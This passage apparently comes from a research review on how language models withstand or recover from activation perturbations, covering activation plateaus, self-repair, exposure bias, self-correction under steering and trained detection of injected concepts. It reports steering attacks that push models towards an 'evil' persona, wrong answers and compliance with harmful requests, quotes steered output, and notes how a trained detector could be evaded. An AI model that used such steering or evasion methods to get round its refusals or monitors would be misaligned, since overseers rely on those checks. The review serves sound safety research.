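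*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved a related result for classifiers. If the boundary between two classes isn't too curved, a random perturbation has to be roughly √d times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the decision, where d is the number of dimensions. The paper's estimates agreed well with measurements on image networks. If an attacker can search for the worst perturbation within m randomly chosen directions, the factor drops to √(d/m). In 4,096 dimensions, it is 64 for a single random direction and about 10 for a search over 41 directions, 1% of the total. Searching even a small fraction of the directions therefore greatly reduces the size of perturbation needed, which helps explain why latent adversarial training searches for its perturbations.

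### Pushes that land on another plausible state

The score formula also implies that some perturbations can't be undone from the perturbed state alone. Suppose a model had only two natural states, −3 for answering and +3 for refusing, both equally common, and training added noise of variance 1. The best restorer is then

r(x̃) = 3 tanh(3x̃)

If a push of 2 moves an answering state from −3 to −1, the restorer returns −2.99, which almost undoes the push. If a push of 4 moves it to +1, the restorer returns +2.99, so the correction moves the state further in the direction of the push. If a push of 6 moves it to +3, the correction is practically zero, because nothing distinguishes that state from one that started there.

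Training on this exact push doesn't solve the problem. Suppose training moves half of all answering states from −3 to +3 and always uses the original state as the target. Then one third of the states at +3 started at −3, so refusing is still the better guess. A restorer trained on squared error would map +3 to +1, which is neither natural state.

The model needs other evidence, most obviously the prompt. Suppose the user has asked why the sky is blue, a question the model would naturally refuse one time in a thousand. If half of the answering states again move to +3, a state found at +3 has a 99.8% probability of having started at −3. A transformer can use this evidence because attention gives its later layers access to the question. The evidence is weaker if the perturbation also covers the prompt's tokens.

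*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* illustrates the problem in a real model. It describes a network trained to remove noise from a billion Llama activations, one token at a time and without access to the prompt. To clean up a steered activation, the procedure blends it with an equal share of random noise, then removes the noise in 20 steps. This made the text more fluent at a given strength of the steered concept. It did not restore the model's original behaviour and was not meant to, because the noise level was a compromise between repairing the activation and keeping its meaning.

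When the experimenters steered Llama towards an "evil" persona, denoising the activations let them steer harder at the same fluency, and the answers became more evil. Asked about digital privacy, the model described itself as "watching and listening to the screams of despair". The denoiser had made the state more plausible without removing the persona. More noise would presumably have erased more of the persona, but also more of the state's information about the question.

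### What the theory predicts for recovery training

Training with random noise should help most against random noise and much less against a steering vector of equal length. One could test this by training one copy of a model on random vectors and another on steering vectors of the same length, then testing both on concepts that appeared in neither training set. If the copy trained on random noise did just as well, the dimension argument would be missing something important. For instance, the model might have learned to check its state against the prompt, which would work for perturbations in any direction.

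Training with random noise should also improve coherence before it improves values. Incoherent states are rare in ordinary text, so correcting towards more likely states tends to move the model away from them. Refusing and complying are both common, and the score does not favour whichever one fits the request. A fair test would measure fluency and attack success rate on the same steered answers.

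The average extra loss from small random noise should grow with the square of the noise's length, and noise training should reduce that loss at every noise length. The reduction should be smaller if ordinary training has already produced flat regions around natural states. For a directed push, the theory predicts that the trained model returns to its original answer unless the push exceeds a threshold, beyond which it settles on a different answer and states it fluently. Better denoising should make this switch more complete.

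The threshold should be higher when the prompt clearly calls for one answer than when several would do, and lower when the prompt's tokens are perturbed too. If training had only made the model less sensitive to noise, leaving those tokens unperturbed should make little difference to whether the model recovers from a large perturbation.

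## How well ordinary models repair disturbances without training for it

Ordinary language models already undo some disturbances without being trained to. Recovery training has to improve on that baseline, because a model that withstands a disturbance after training may have withstood it before. Researchers have measured the baseline within a single pass through the network, on damaged prompts, and over long generated texts.

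### Flat regions around natural states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, fed ten-token snippets of web text to GPT-2 small. Near the start of the network, they rotated the last token's activation in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a large perturbation that moves the activation by 68% of its length. They call this range of little change an activation plateau, and found none when they started from a randomly drawn artificial activation.

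The theory of superposition motivated the search for plateaus. It holds that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, so each concept leaks slightly into the others and the layers have to suppress the leakage. A commenter objected that plateaus could appear without superposition, and Heimersheim accepted that some other kind of error correction might explain them.

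A push towards another real activation is a more relevant test for steering than a random push. These pushes seemed to end the plateau at a smaller angle than random pushes did, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison because follow-up work suggested that the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activation at the last token of one prompt, after the first layer, and moved it in a straight line to another prompt's value in 50 steps. In one example, the first prompt was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model would continue with "quiet", and the second ended in "was in", with "a" as the most likely next word. The output hardly changed at first, jumped partway through, and then hardly changed again. For prompts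 with similar meanings, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly steady rate.

They then repeated this on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and grew steeper during training, and untrained networks had none. Several other model families showed the same pattern, but Google's Gemma did not. Next-token training therefore tends to produce flat regions by itself, so training with small random noise has less to add. The curves also resemble the behaviour that denoising theory predicts for a restorer with two natural states, which reverses a small push away from one state but carries a large push through to the other.

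*Activation plateaus* found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large become a little flatter with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed throughout the blend eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The blended states cluster around the two natural states as they pass through the layers, so the network moves disturbed states back rather than merely ignoring the disturbance.

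Resistance to a disturbance builds up over layers, so the network counteracts a late push less than an early one. Janiak and colleagues saw a less abrupt change in the output when they blended activations after the seventh layer of a Qwen model instead of the first. A steering vector added halfway through a network would probably meet less resistance than the early pushes in most of these experiments.

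The flat regions also seem to exist only around states the model itself produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found none around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder latents. A push that moves a state out of its flat region may therefore leave it somewhere without one, where the next small disturbance has a larger effect.

### Compensation for missing parts

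Removing a component is another way to disturb a forward pass. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, one can calculate each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the most likely answer, which is the score the model converts into a probability. If nothing compensated, the logit would fall by at least the removed layer's contribution.

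In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of it came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. For example, when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18, layer 20 partly made up for the loss. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. The earliest layers contribute little to the logit directly, but removing them did a lot of damage because later layers depend on them.

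Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and tested several model families on ordinary text. They define

repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair occurred for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied so much between tokens that no single percentage describes it. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction.

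Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling raises everything else by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate this effect at roughly 30%, which they treat as a rough indication. They describe the figure in one place as a share of the repair and in another as a share of the head's contribution.

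Individual neurons in the MLP layers account for part of the remaining repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that helped most differed from prompt to prompt.

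It is unclear why models do this. McGrath and colleagues point out that a deployed model never loses a layer, so the ability looks like a waste of parameters. Their model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly sets internal values to zero during training, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may simply reduce whatever error remains in the prediction, so a later head reduces the error if an earlier one has not. But they note that models don't seem to repair some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token.

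Compensating for a missing contribution is also a different problem from cancelling an unwanted one. The rescaling even works against the model when something unwanted is added. Adding a vector as long as the residual stream and perpendicular to it makes the stream 41% longer, and rescaling then shrinks everything already in the stream to 71% of its former size. Rushing and Nanda's closest test of an addition fed a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, which would dampen the addition, but others contributed more.

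### Damaged prompts

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the input text instead of the activations. They trained two small transformers, with attention layers but no MLPs, on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 or 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7. They then replaced some of the numbers and asked the models for the next number in the original sequence. With 10% of the numbers replaced by zeros, the larger model was right 94.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% replaced and to 22.6% with half replaced.

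These models were never trained on damaged sequences, but they were trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which gave them some exposure to damaged internal states. The sequences are also highly redundant. If a sequence rises by a constant amount, two intact neighbouring entries are enough to continue it, so a model can succeed by ignoring the damaged entries without reconstructing them.

To see where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran a damaged sequence and swapped in activations from the intact version at selected positions. In the first layer, a swap at a damaged position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as a swap at an intact one. A few layers later, the intact positions mattered more, and by the last layers nearly all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the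 same progression. Attention evidently carries the effects of the damage to other positions early on, so any later repair has to happen at those positions too.

No single attention layer seemed essential. When Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy at 30% damage fell only from 67.0% to 65.0%, averaged over the choice of layer.

In the small models, Garg and Beck measured the cosine similarity between the activations of the damaged and intact runs at the final position, which is 1 when the activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It stayed near 0.95 in successful cases and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer in failures. The similarity predicted success with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the layer and the kind of damage. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than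 a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. They calculated the AUC separately for each damage rate, so that it wouldn't simply reflect heavily damaged prompts failing more often. But computing the similarity requires the intact prompt, which a deployed system doesn't have.

In the pretrained models, cosine similarity was a less reliable guide. A classifier given only the damaged prompt's activation after the first layer predicted failure with an average AUC of 0.78. Some of that performance may come from measuring how damaged each prompt was, because the test pooled all levels of damage. Another classifier distinguished damaged prompts from intact ones almost perfectly from the earliest layers, so the activations contain information about the damage even when the model goes on to fail.

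The tests on pretrained models are also lenient. In the multiple-choice tasks, Garg and Beck scrambled the question but left the answer options intact. For a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when rubbed, a model could plausibly pick "dry palms" from the options and a few surviving words. These models had presumably also seen much misspelled text in training. Scrambled spelling reduced their performance less than deleted or replaced words did, and irrelevant sentences reduced it least.

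Garg and Beck also made a measurement relevant to the curvature penalty from denoising theory. They moved the intact activation towards the damaged one and compared the actual change in the logit with a straight-line prediction. A quarter of the way along, the prediction error was about twice as large in failed cases as in successful ones, and at the full distance it was about four times as large. Failures therefore tend to lie in more sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning the larger of their small models on sequences with half the numbers set to zero reduced this curvature. The damage rate at which accuracy dropped to 50% rose from 40% to 90%, so the network could learn to tolerate much more damage than it did without this training. Accuracy on intact sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%.

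### Errors in the model's own text

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human text and generating from the model's own output, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested whether a model's errors build up as it writes. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a real passage or one it had written itself. If errors built up, the continuations of its own passages should have been worse, and the difference should have grown with passage length. On automatic measures of quality and diversity, the difference was about 1% or less, and it did not grow as the passage lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60-token passages 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after the model's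 own.

He and colleagues also gave the model real passages with the words in random order. This lowered the quality of its writing by 6% to 10% on one measure, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing, so it was recovering from the disturbance and not just resisting it.

However, the model mainly recovers fluency. The automatic measures compared its output with Wikipedia text in general, not with the passage's topic. After a passage of random words, the model wrote grammatical sentences about "New Canterbury City". He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored all context would pass their test.

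Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They let the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings, up to a total of 512 tokens, and compared its probabilities at each step with those of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia. They then divided the error on the model's own text by the error expected if mistakes did not build up. The total error grew nearly with the square of the length, as the worst-case bound for behaviour cloning allows.

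The curve's shape is more alarming than its size, which is far below the worst case. Always choosing the most likely token produced 61% more error than there would be if errors did not build up, according to the paper's table, or over 70% more according to a figure caption. The total after 512 tokens was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the amount expected without build-up, compared with 512 times in the worst case. The excess fell to 39% with ordinary random sampling and to 25% with more randomness.

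These results are less contradictory than they seem. He et al. used random sampling and mostly looked at short passages. If the 39% excess applies to the full 512 tokens and grew in proportion to length, it would have been about 5% after 60 tokens. The two papers also measure different things, since a text can drift from what the reference model would write and still read well. And the reference model used by Arora et al. may be unreliable on strange text, because it too learned from human-written text.

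Always choosing the likeliest token can trap a model in a loop. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 kept repeating a sentence about a broken blockade. Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, studied such loops in 12,000 texts from 11 models at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At low temperatures, most texts became repetitive. On average, the share of repetitive texts fell below half at a temperature of about 0.52, and it was 7% at a temperature of 1. Whether a model recovers therefore depends on the sampling as well as its weights, so a fair test of recovery training has to use the same temperature before and after training.

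Johnson and colleagues also pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-70B while it generated text. They applied pushes of several strengths along a direction they had found to track repetition, and along four unrelated directions. The change in repetition correlated only weakly (0.20) with how far a push immediately moved the state along the repetition direction, but strongly (0.84) with how far the state had moved along it at later tokens. A measurement inside one forward pass, such as the width of a plateau, may therefore be a poor predictor of how a push affects a whole answer.

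Plausible mistakes seem to do more lasting harm than scrambled words. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models make more errors on long tasks when their context contains their own earlier errors. Making the models larger did not solve this, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. Yang et al. (2025) inserted unhelpful thoughts into the reasoning of models of this kind. The models often failed to recover, even though they could usually identify the same thoughts as unhelpful when asked.

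One would expect this difference from next-token training. Text that contains mistakes tends to contain more of them later, so a model that predicts text well may continue in the same way. Scrambled words suggest no particular continuation. To recover from a plausible mistake, the model has to depart from the pattern in its context, and next-token training rewards that only when the training text includes corrections.

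### Stability without good values

These experiments measured fluency, accuracy or changes in next-token probabilities, but none tested whether a disturbed model keeps refusing harmful requests, stays honest or retains any other value. The same repair may not protect values, because a flat region stabilises whatever behaviour it contains. That could include misplaced refusals like the one Finlayson and colleagues induced with a single push.

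Denoising theory predicts a threshold beyond which a push would turn a refusal into stable compliance, and Janiak and colleagues' method could locate it. One could blend the activations of a harmful request that the model refuses with those of a harmless request that it answers, and record the point at which the model stops refusing. Recovery training that protects values should move that point further from the harmful request's unperturbed activations. If training only made the switch from refusal to compliance more abrupt, the model would answer more clearly on both sides of the threshold, but a push of the same size would still make it comply.

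## Whether noticing a perturbation helps a model resist it

Ordinary models repair many small disturbances without mentioning them. Sometimes a steered model also writes that it has made a mistake, or answers "yes" when asked whether its activations contain anything foreign. The evidence so far suggests that noticing a perturbation does not lead to better behaviour, so teaching models to notice may not be an easy way to make them robust. McKenzie and colleagues found that a model can correct itself just by reading what it has written, without sensing the perturbation, and the models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained to report perturbations became easier to steer.

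### Self-correction while the steering continues

McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or make an omelette. While a model answered, they boosted one sparse autoencoder latent unrelated to the question at every token.

For each question, the researchers excluded the 100 latents most active in a normal answer. They also discarded the half of the latents with the most abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise steering with abstract latents as abnormal. This kept a latent for Hawaiian tourism itineraries, for example, but removed one for rejecting the user's request diplomatically. The results therefore describe perturbations that are relatively easy to notice and leave out many that would affect a model's refusals.

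The same boost can derail an answer or leave it untouched, depending on which latent is boosted. McKenzie and colleagues therefore searched, for each latent, for the strength that lowered the average score of first attempts to 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92. Individual steered scores varied widely around 30, since most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

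A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer wherever the model being tested explicitly started again, and scored every attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. In 3.8% of answers the last attempt scored higher than the first, so about half of the restarts helped. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, although it is a form of recovery, because the answer goes wrong first. The four smaller models showed this resistance in less than 1% of answers. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts.

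Any increase in score counts as a success, but the corrected answers were often still contaminated. The answer that explained probability through body positions rose from 0 to 75 after its restart, but the new version included Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

The gap between the 70B model and the others could come from its size, architecture or training, and five models are too few to tell. The choice of layer may also have inflated the rate. The autoencoder was for layer 50 of 80, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because self-correction was clearer there. That fits the finding that networks counteract perturbations in early layers better than in late ones. The rate doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Vectors they computed from Wikipedia article titles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 answers.

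### What makes corrections more or less frequent

In a separate run, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at ten strengths around the calibrated value. Restarts were most common slightly below that value, at 2.7% of answers, where the steering was strong enough to derail the answer but weak enough for the model to write a new one. The rate is lower than 7.4% because all latents received the same boost, which was too much for some and too little for others. Each strength had about 226 answers, so the peak is six restarts, two of which succeeded. Corrections plausibly become rare once the text turns into repetition, but we can't tell from these numbers exactly where that happens.

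Adding one sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect. When the model was told to stop and "force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic, the share of answers with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. First attempts were no better than before, and still only about half of the restarts helped. Other versions of the prompt named the boosted latent and told the model to ignore it. Averaged over the five models, these improved the answers less than the general instruction did, so telling a model which latent is boosted seems to have no special value.

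McKenzie and colleagues looked for an internal monitor by comparing the latents that respond when an answer matches its question with those that respond when it belongs to a different question. They found 26 candidates. Setting all of them to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the quality of first attempts hardly changed. When they instead zeroed 26 random latents that were equally active, the rate of successful restarts was 4.2%, so the reduction isn't just a result of damaging the network.

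It is less clear whether the 26 latents monitor anything. Eight of them tend to be more active in on-topic text, the opposite of what we would expect if they detected off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues tested the effect of removing latents on 20 new questions, with about 240 answers per condition. Successful restarts fell from twelve to seven when they removed only these eight, to eight when they removed the other 18, and to nine when they removed all 26. The paper gives the reduction on new questions as 30 to 45%, but for the full set it is about a quarter. The latents contribute to self-correction in some way, but most corrections happen without them.

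### Reading the text is enough to prompt a correction

A steered model might restart its answer because it detects that its activations are abnormal, or because it responds to its own off-topic words as it would to a user's mistake. McKenzie and colleagues separated these two explanations with their prefill test, in which an unsteered copy of the model continued the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the steered model's off-topic answers.

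The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. The steered model, answering the same questions without a prefill, restarted in 2 to 3% of answers, and only about half of those restarts helped. The unsteered copy had no perturbation to detect, so the text alone must have prompted its corrections.

The difference in success is better supported than the difference in frequency. The test required long off-topic openings, so it excluded questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early. This lowered the steered model's self-correction rate to 2 to 3%, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment, but its success rate was about half in both samples.

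The steered model corrected itself much less often than a copy that had only the text, presumably because the steering continued to affect every token of the second attempt. This result also counts against the idea that a perturbation gives a model useful warning.

Even without steering, at least 86% of the continuations contained no explicit restart. Some of them may have returned to the question without comment, which the judge didn't count as a restart. Others probably didn't return to it.

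### Staying on topic after the correction

Once the steered model has corrected itself, it has to keep writing about the question while the push continues. It may manage this simply because its most recent text is on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this explanation on 447 successful self-corrections, with a judge that scored only how relevant the continuation was:

| What the judge scored | Mean score |
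|---|---|
| Steered text with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Steered text after an on-topic passage from the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| The steered model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage, which was as long as the corrected part of the original answer, raised the score by 21.8 points, while the natural corrections raised it by 45.8. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent context explains about half of the improvement. They offer several explanations for the rest. An admission of error may be stronger context than ordinary on-topic text, correcting may engage other mechanisms in the network, or the model may use the perturbation itself as a clue to what to suppress.

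Selection could also explain part of the result. A self-correction counted as successful only if the later attempt scored higher than the earlier one, so the 54.5 comes from runs that had already improved. The other two conditions had no such filter. About half of all restarts fail, and including those failures would lower the figure by an unknown amount. The matched-prefix test shows that on-topic context helps a model withstand steering, but it is weak evidence that self-correction adds further resistance.

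### Training on written self-corrections

If text is enough to prompt a correction, training on texts that contain corrections looks promising. McKenzie and colleagues tried this with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely restarts by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the examples, such as an answer about adding fractions that strays into Roman aqueducts and is then corrected. The nine training sets contained between 10% and 90% self-corrections, and the rest were normal answers. After each training run, the researchers recalibrated the steering so that first attempts again scored about 30.

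The model restarted more often under steering when its training set contained more self-corrections. But the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same across all nine training sets, so the model produced more successful corrections only because it made more attempts.

This training ran without active steering. The examples showed the model what a restart looks like and when to write one, but it never had to write a good answer while a steering vector was altering its activations. The prefill test suggests that the model needed this practice, since the larger model's restarts succeeded 95% of the time without steering and half the time with it. Imitation learning theory supports this explanation, because DAgger's guarantee covers only the perturbations that were active during training. McKenzie and colleagues list training under active steering as a next step.

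The model had practised on the same 38 questions used in the test and still did not correct itself more successfully, which makes the failure more telling. However, the recalibration could have hidden a benefit. If training had made the model harder to push off topic, recalibration would have strengthened the push to bring first attempts back to 30. The experiment therefore measured recovery from equally bad first attempts and was not designed to detect an increase in resistance. It also covers only one small model and one recipe.

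### Asking a model whether anything has been injected

A model that corrects itself after reading its own rambling isn't introspecting in the usual sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires an introspective report to depend directly on the internal state it describes, not by way of the model's output. To test this, Lindsey told several of Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject thoughts into them, added a concept vector to the activations, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

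Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The production models essentially never reported an injection when there was none. Random vectors worked less well. The model noticed none of them until they were as long as concept vectors at four times the usual strength, and it noticed 9 in 100 at that length.

Detection, like self-correction, occurred only at middle strengths. The model usually missed weak injections. At high strengths it began to talk about the concept and lost track of the question, and at still higher strengths its text became garbled. Injections also sometimes influenced the model without being detected. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. With injections in later layers, the model sometimes noticed only after it had written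 the word. In one answer it began with a denial, drifted into the word "amphitheaters", and broke off with "wait, that's odd". This looks much like the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues counted.

Lindsey got these results after telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected concept. Detection would usually have to work without such a hint to serve as a defence against tampering.

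Another of Lindsey's experiments may explain why steering makes self-correction rarer. Lindsey planted an unrelated word, "bread", as the model's answer, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the planted word, the model accepted the word as intended. A perturbation can therefore make a model treat inserted text as its own. In the prefill test, the unsteered copy read off-topic text that had no support in its activations. The steered model's activations agreed with what it had written, which may have made it less likely to correct itself.

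### Where the reports come from

How models produce such reports is partly understood. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, using vectors for 500 concepts. In the layers soon after the injection, some features respond to perturbations in many different directions. They suppress features in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in still later layers, so a model can detect a perturbation without being able to name the concept, or the reverse.

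The base model, trained only on next-token prediction, reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In a second model family, OLMo, detection became reliable only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers did not produce it. Most recovery training uses ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to teach detection unless the examples explicitly include it.

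Post-training also suppresses detection, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the experimenters removed the refusal direction from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. They used half the usual steering strength for this comparison, because the edited model lost coherence at higher strengths. Removing a model's refusals can therefore improve its detection while leaving it less able to stay coherent under strong steering.

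A model can also contain a signal of the perturbation that it doesn't report. In Qwen, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection when they decoded the intermediate layers, but the last layers weakened these signs, and the model generated text denying any injection. Explaining to the model how introspection might work also made it better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected. The information its answers carried about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits if all nine concepts were equally likely.

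Researchers disagree about what the reports mean. One worry is that a large vector simply makes the word "yes" more likely. Lindsey tested for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Claude unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* argues that a single direction in the activations cannot explain all the reports. If it did, then for any two concepts A and B, at most one of the vectors A − B and B − A could trigger a report, because they push in opposite ways along that direction. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, both vectors triggered a report in 23.3% of cases.

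*Introspection or entropy?* applied a test like Lindsey's to open models, checking whether an injection shifts answers towards "yes" only on the question about injected thoughts or also on unrelated factual questions. It concluded that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reviewed a year of such experiments and repeated many of them on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. The strongest candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders can't examine directly.

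This dispute matters less for robustness than one might expect. Detecting a perturbation helps only if the model then corrects its behaviour, whether it relies on a crude signal, such as a general distortion of the output, or on genuine insight into the perturbation. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour itself, preferably in models that detect perturbations reliably.

### Training models to report injections

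Fonseca Rivera and Africa produced such models. They started with the theory of how a detector could work. Suppose that a prompt normally leads to a state near μ, with natural variation described by a covariance matrix Σ, and that steering turns the state into h' by adding αv. If the variation is Gaussian, the best detector computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ)

and reports an injection when s exceeds a threshold. The difference h' − μ is the part of the state that the prompt doesn't explain. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which natural states vary little, and vᵀ measures how far the result points along v. How well this works depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

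SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In the simplest case, v has length 1 and natural states vary by one unit in every direction, so the ratio is α. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector catches 9% of injections at α = 1, 37% at α = 2 and 95% at α = 4. Detection should go from rare to nearly certain over a small range of strengths. It should also depend on direction, because when variation is equal in all directions, a detector built for v does not respond to a vector perpendicular to v.

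Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed vectors for 500 concepts and, during training, added them at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. In half of the detection examples, the model had to report the injection and name the concept. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. In the remaining quarter, the correct answer was that there was nothing to report. Half of these examples contained random noise of the same length as a concept vector, and half contained no injection. To preserve the model's other abilities, they added an equal number of ordinary instruction-following examples without steering. They trained with LoRA for four passes over the data.

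Before training, the seven models detected between 0 and 8% of injections. After training, detection rates on concepts that had not appeared in training ranged from 43.3% for Llama 3 8B to 95.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B, with no false alarms on clean prompts. Qwen also named the concept in 71.2% of cases. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, as abruptly as the theory predicts.

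Detection depended just as much on the vector's direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors in nine other ways and rescaled them to the same length. When a method's vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to those used in training, Gemma detected about 90% or more of them. At a similarity of 0.7 it detected 64%, and below 0.3 it detected less than 10%. Gemma had learned to detect one family of vectors, not abnormal states in general. This was partly by design, since the training data taught the models to ignore random noise, but an attacker could avoid detection by computing the vector differently.

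### Trained detectors were easier to steer

To test whether detecting steering helps a model resist it, Fonseca Rivera and Africa took 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They steered the models towards the wrong answers. The table shows how often the models gave the targeted wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

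| Model | Detection after training | Steered to the wrong answer: original | Steered to the wrong answer: trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

Steering succeeded more often in every trained model, by between 4 and 25 percentage points.

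They tested values on one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, with 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and a steering vector that pushes towards compliance. Detection training alone had raised this model's compliance from 1% to 23%. At the strongest steering, the original model complied with 19% of requests and the trained model with 55%. Of this 36-point gap, 22 points existed before steering. The other 14 arose because steering raised compliance more in the trained model (32 points) than in the original (18 points).

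### Why detection did not help

Part of the PopQA result is an artefact of garbled answers. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, so it could give the targeted wrong answer at most 45% of the time. This makes it look more resistant than it was. It is unclear how much of the increase this explains, because the averages include weaker settings at which the original model presumably garbled fewer answers. Comparing the share of correct answers would be fairer, since neither garbled text nor the targeted answer would count as correct. Garbling can't explain why the trained model complied with more harmful requests without steering.

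The PopQA comparison is also uncertain because Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed separate vectors for the original and trained versions of each model, so the two versions were perturbed differently. But on the harmful requests, both versions of Qwen received a vector computed from the original model, and the trained version still did worse.

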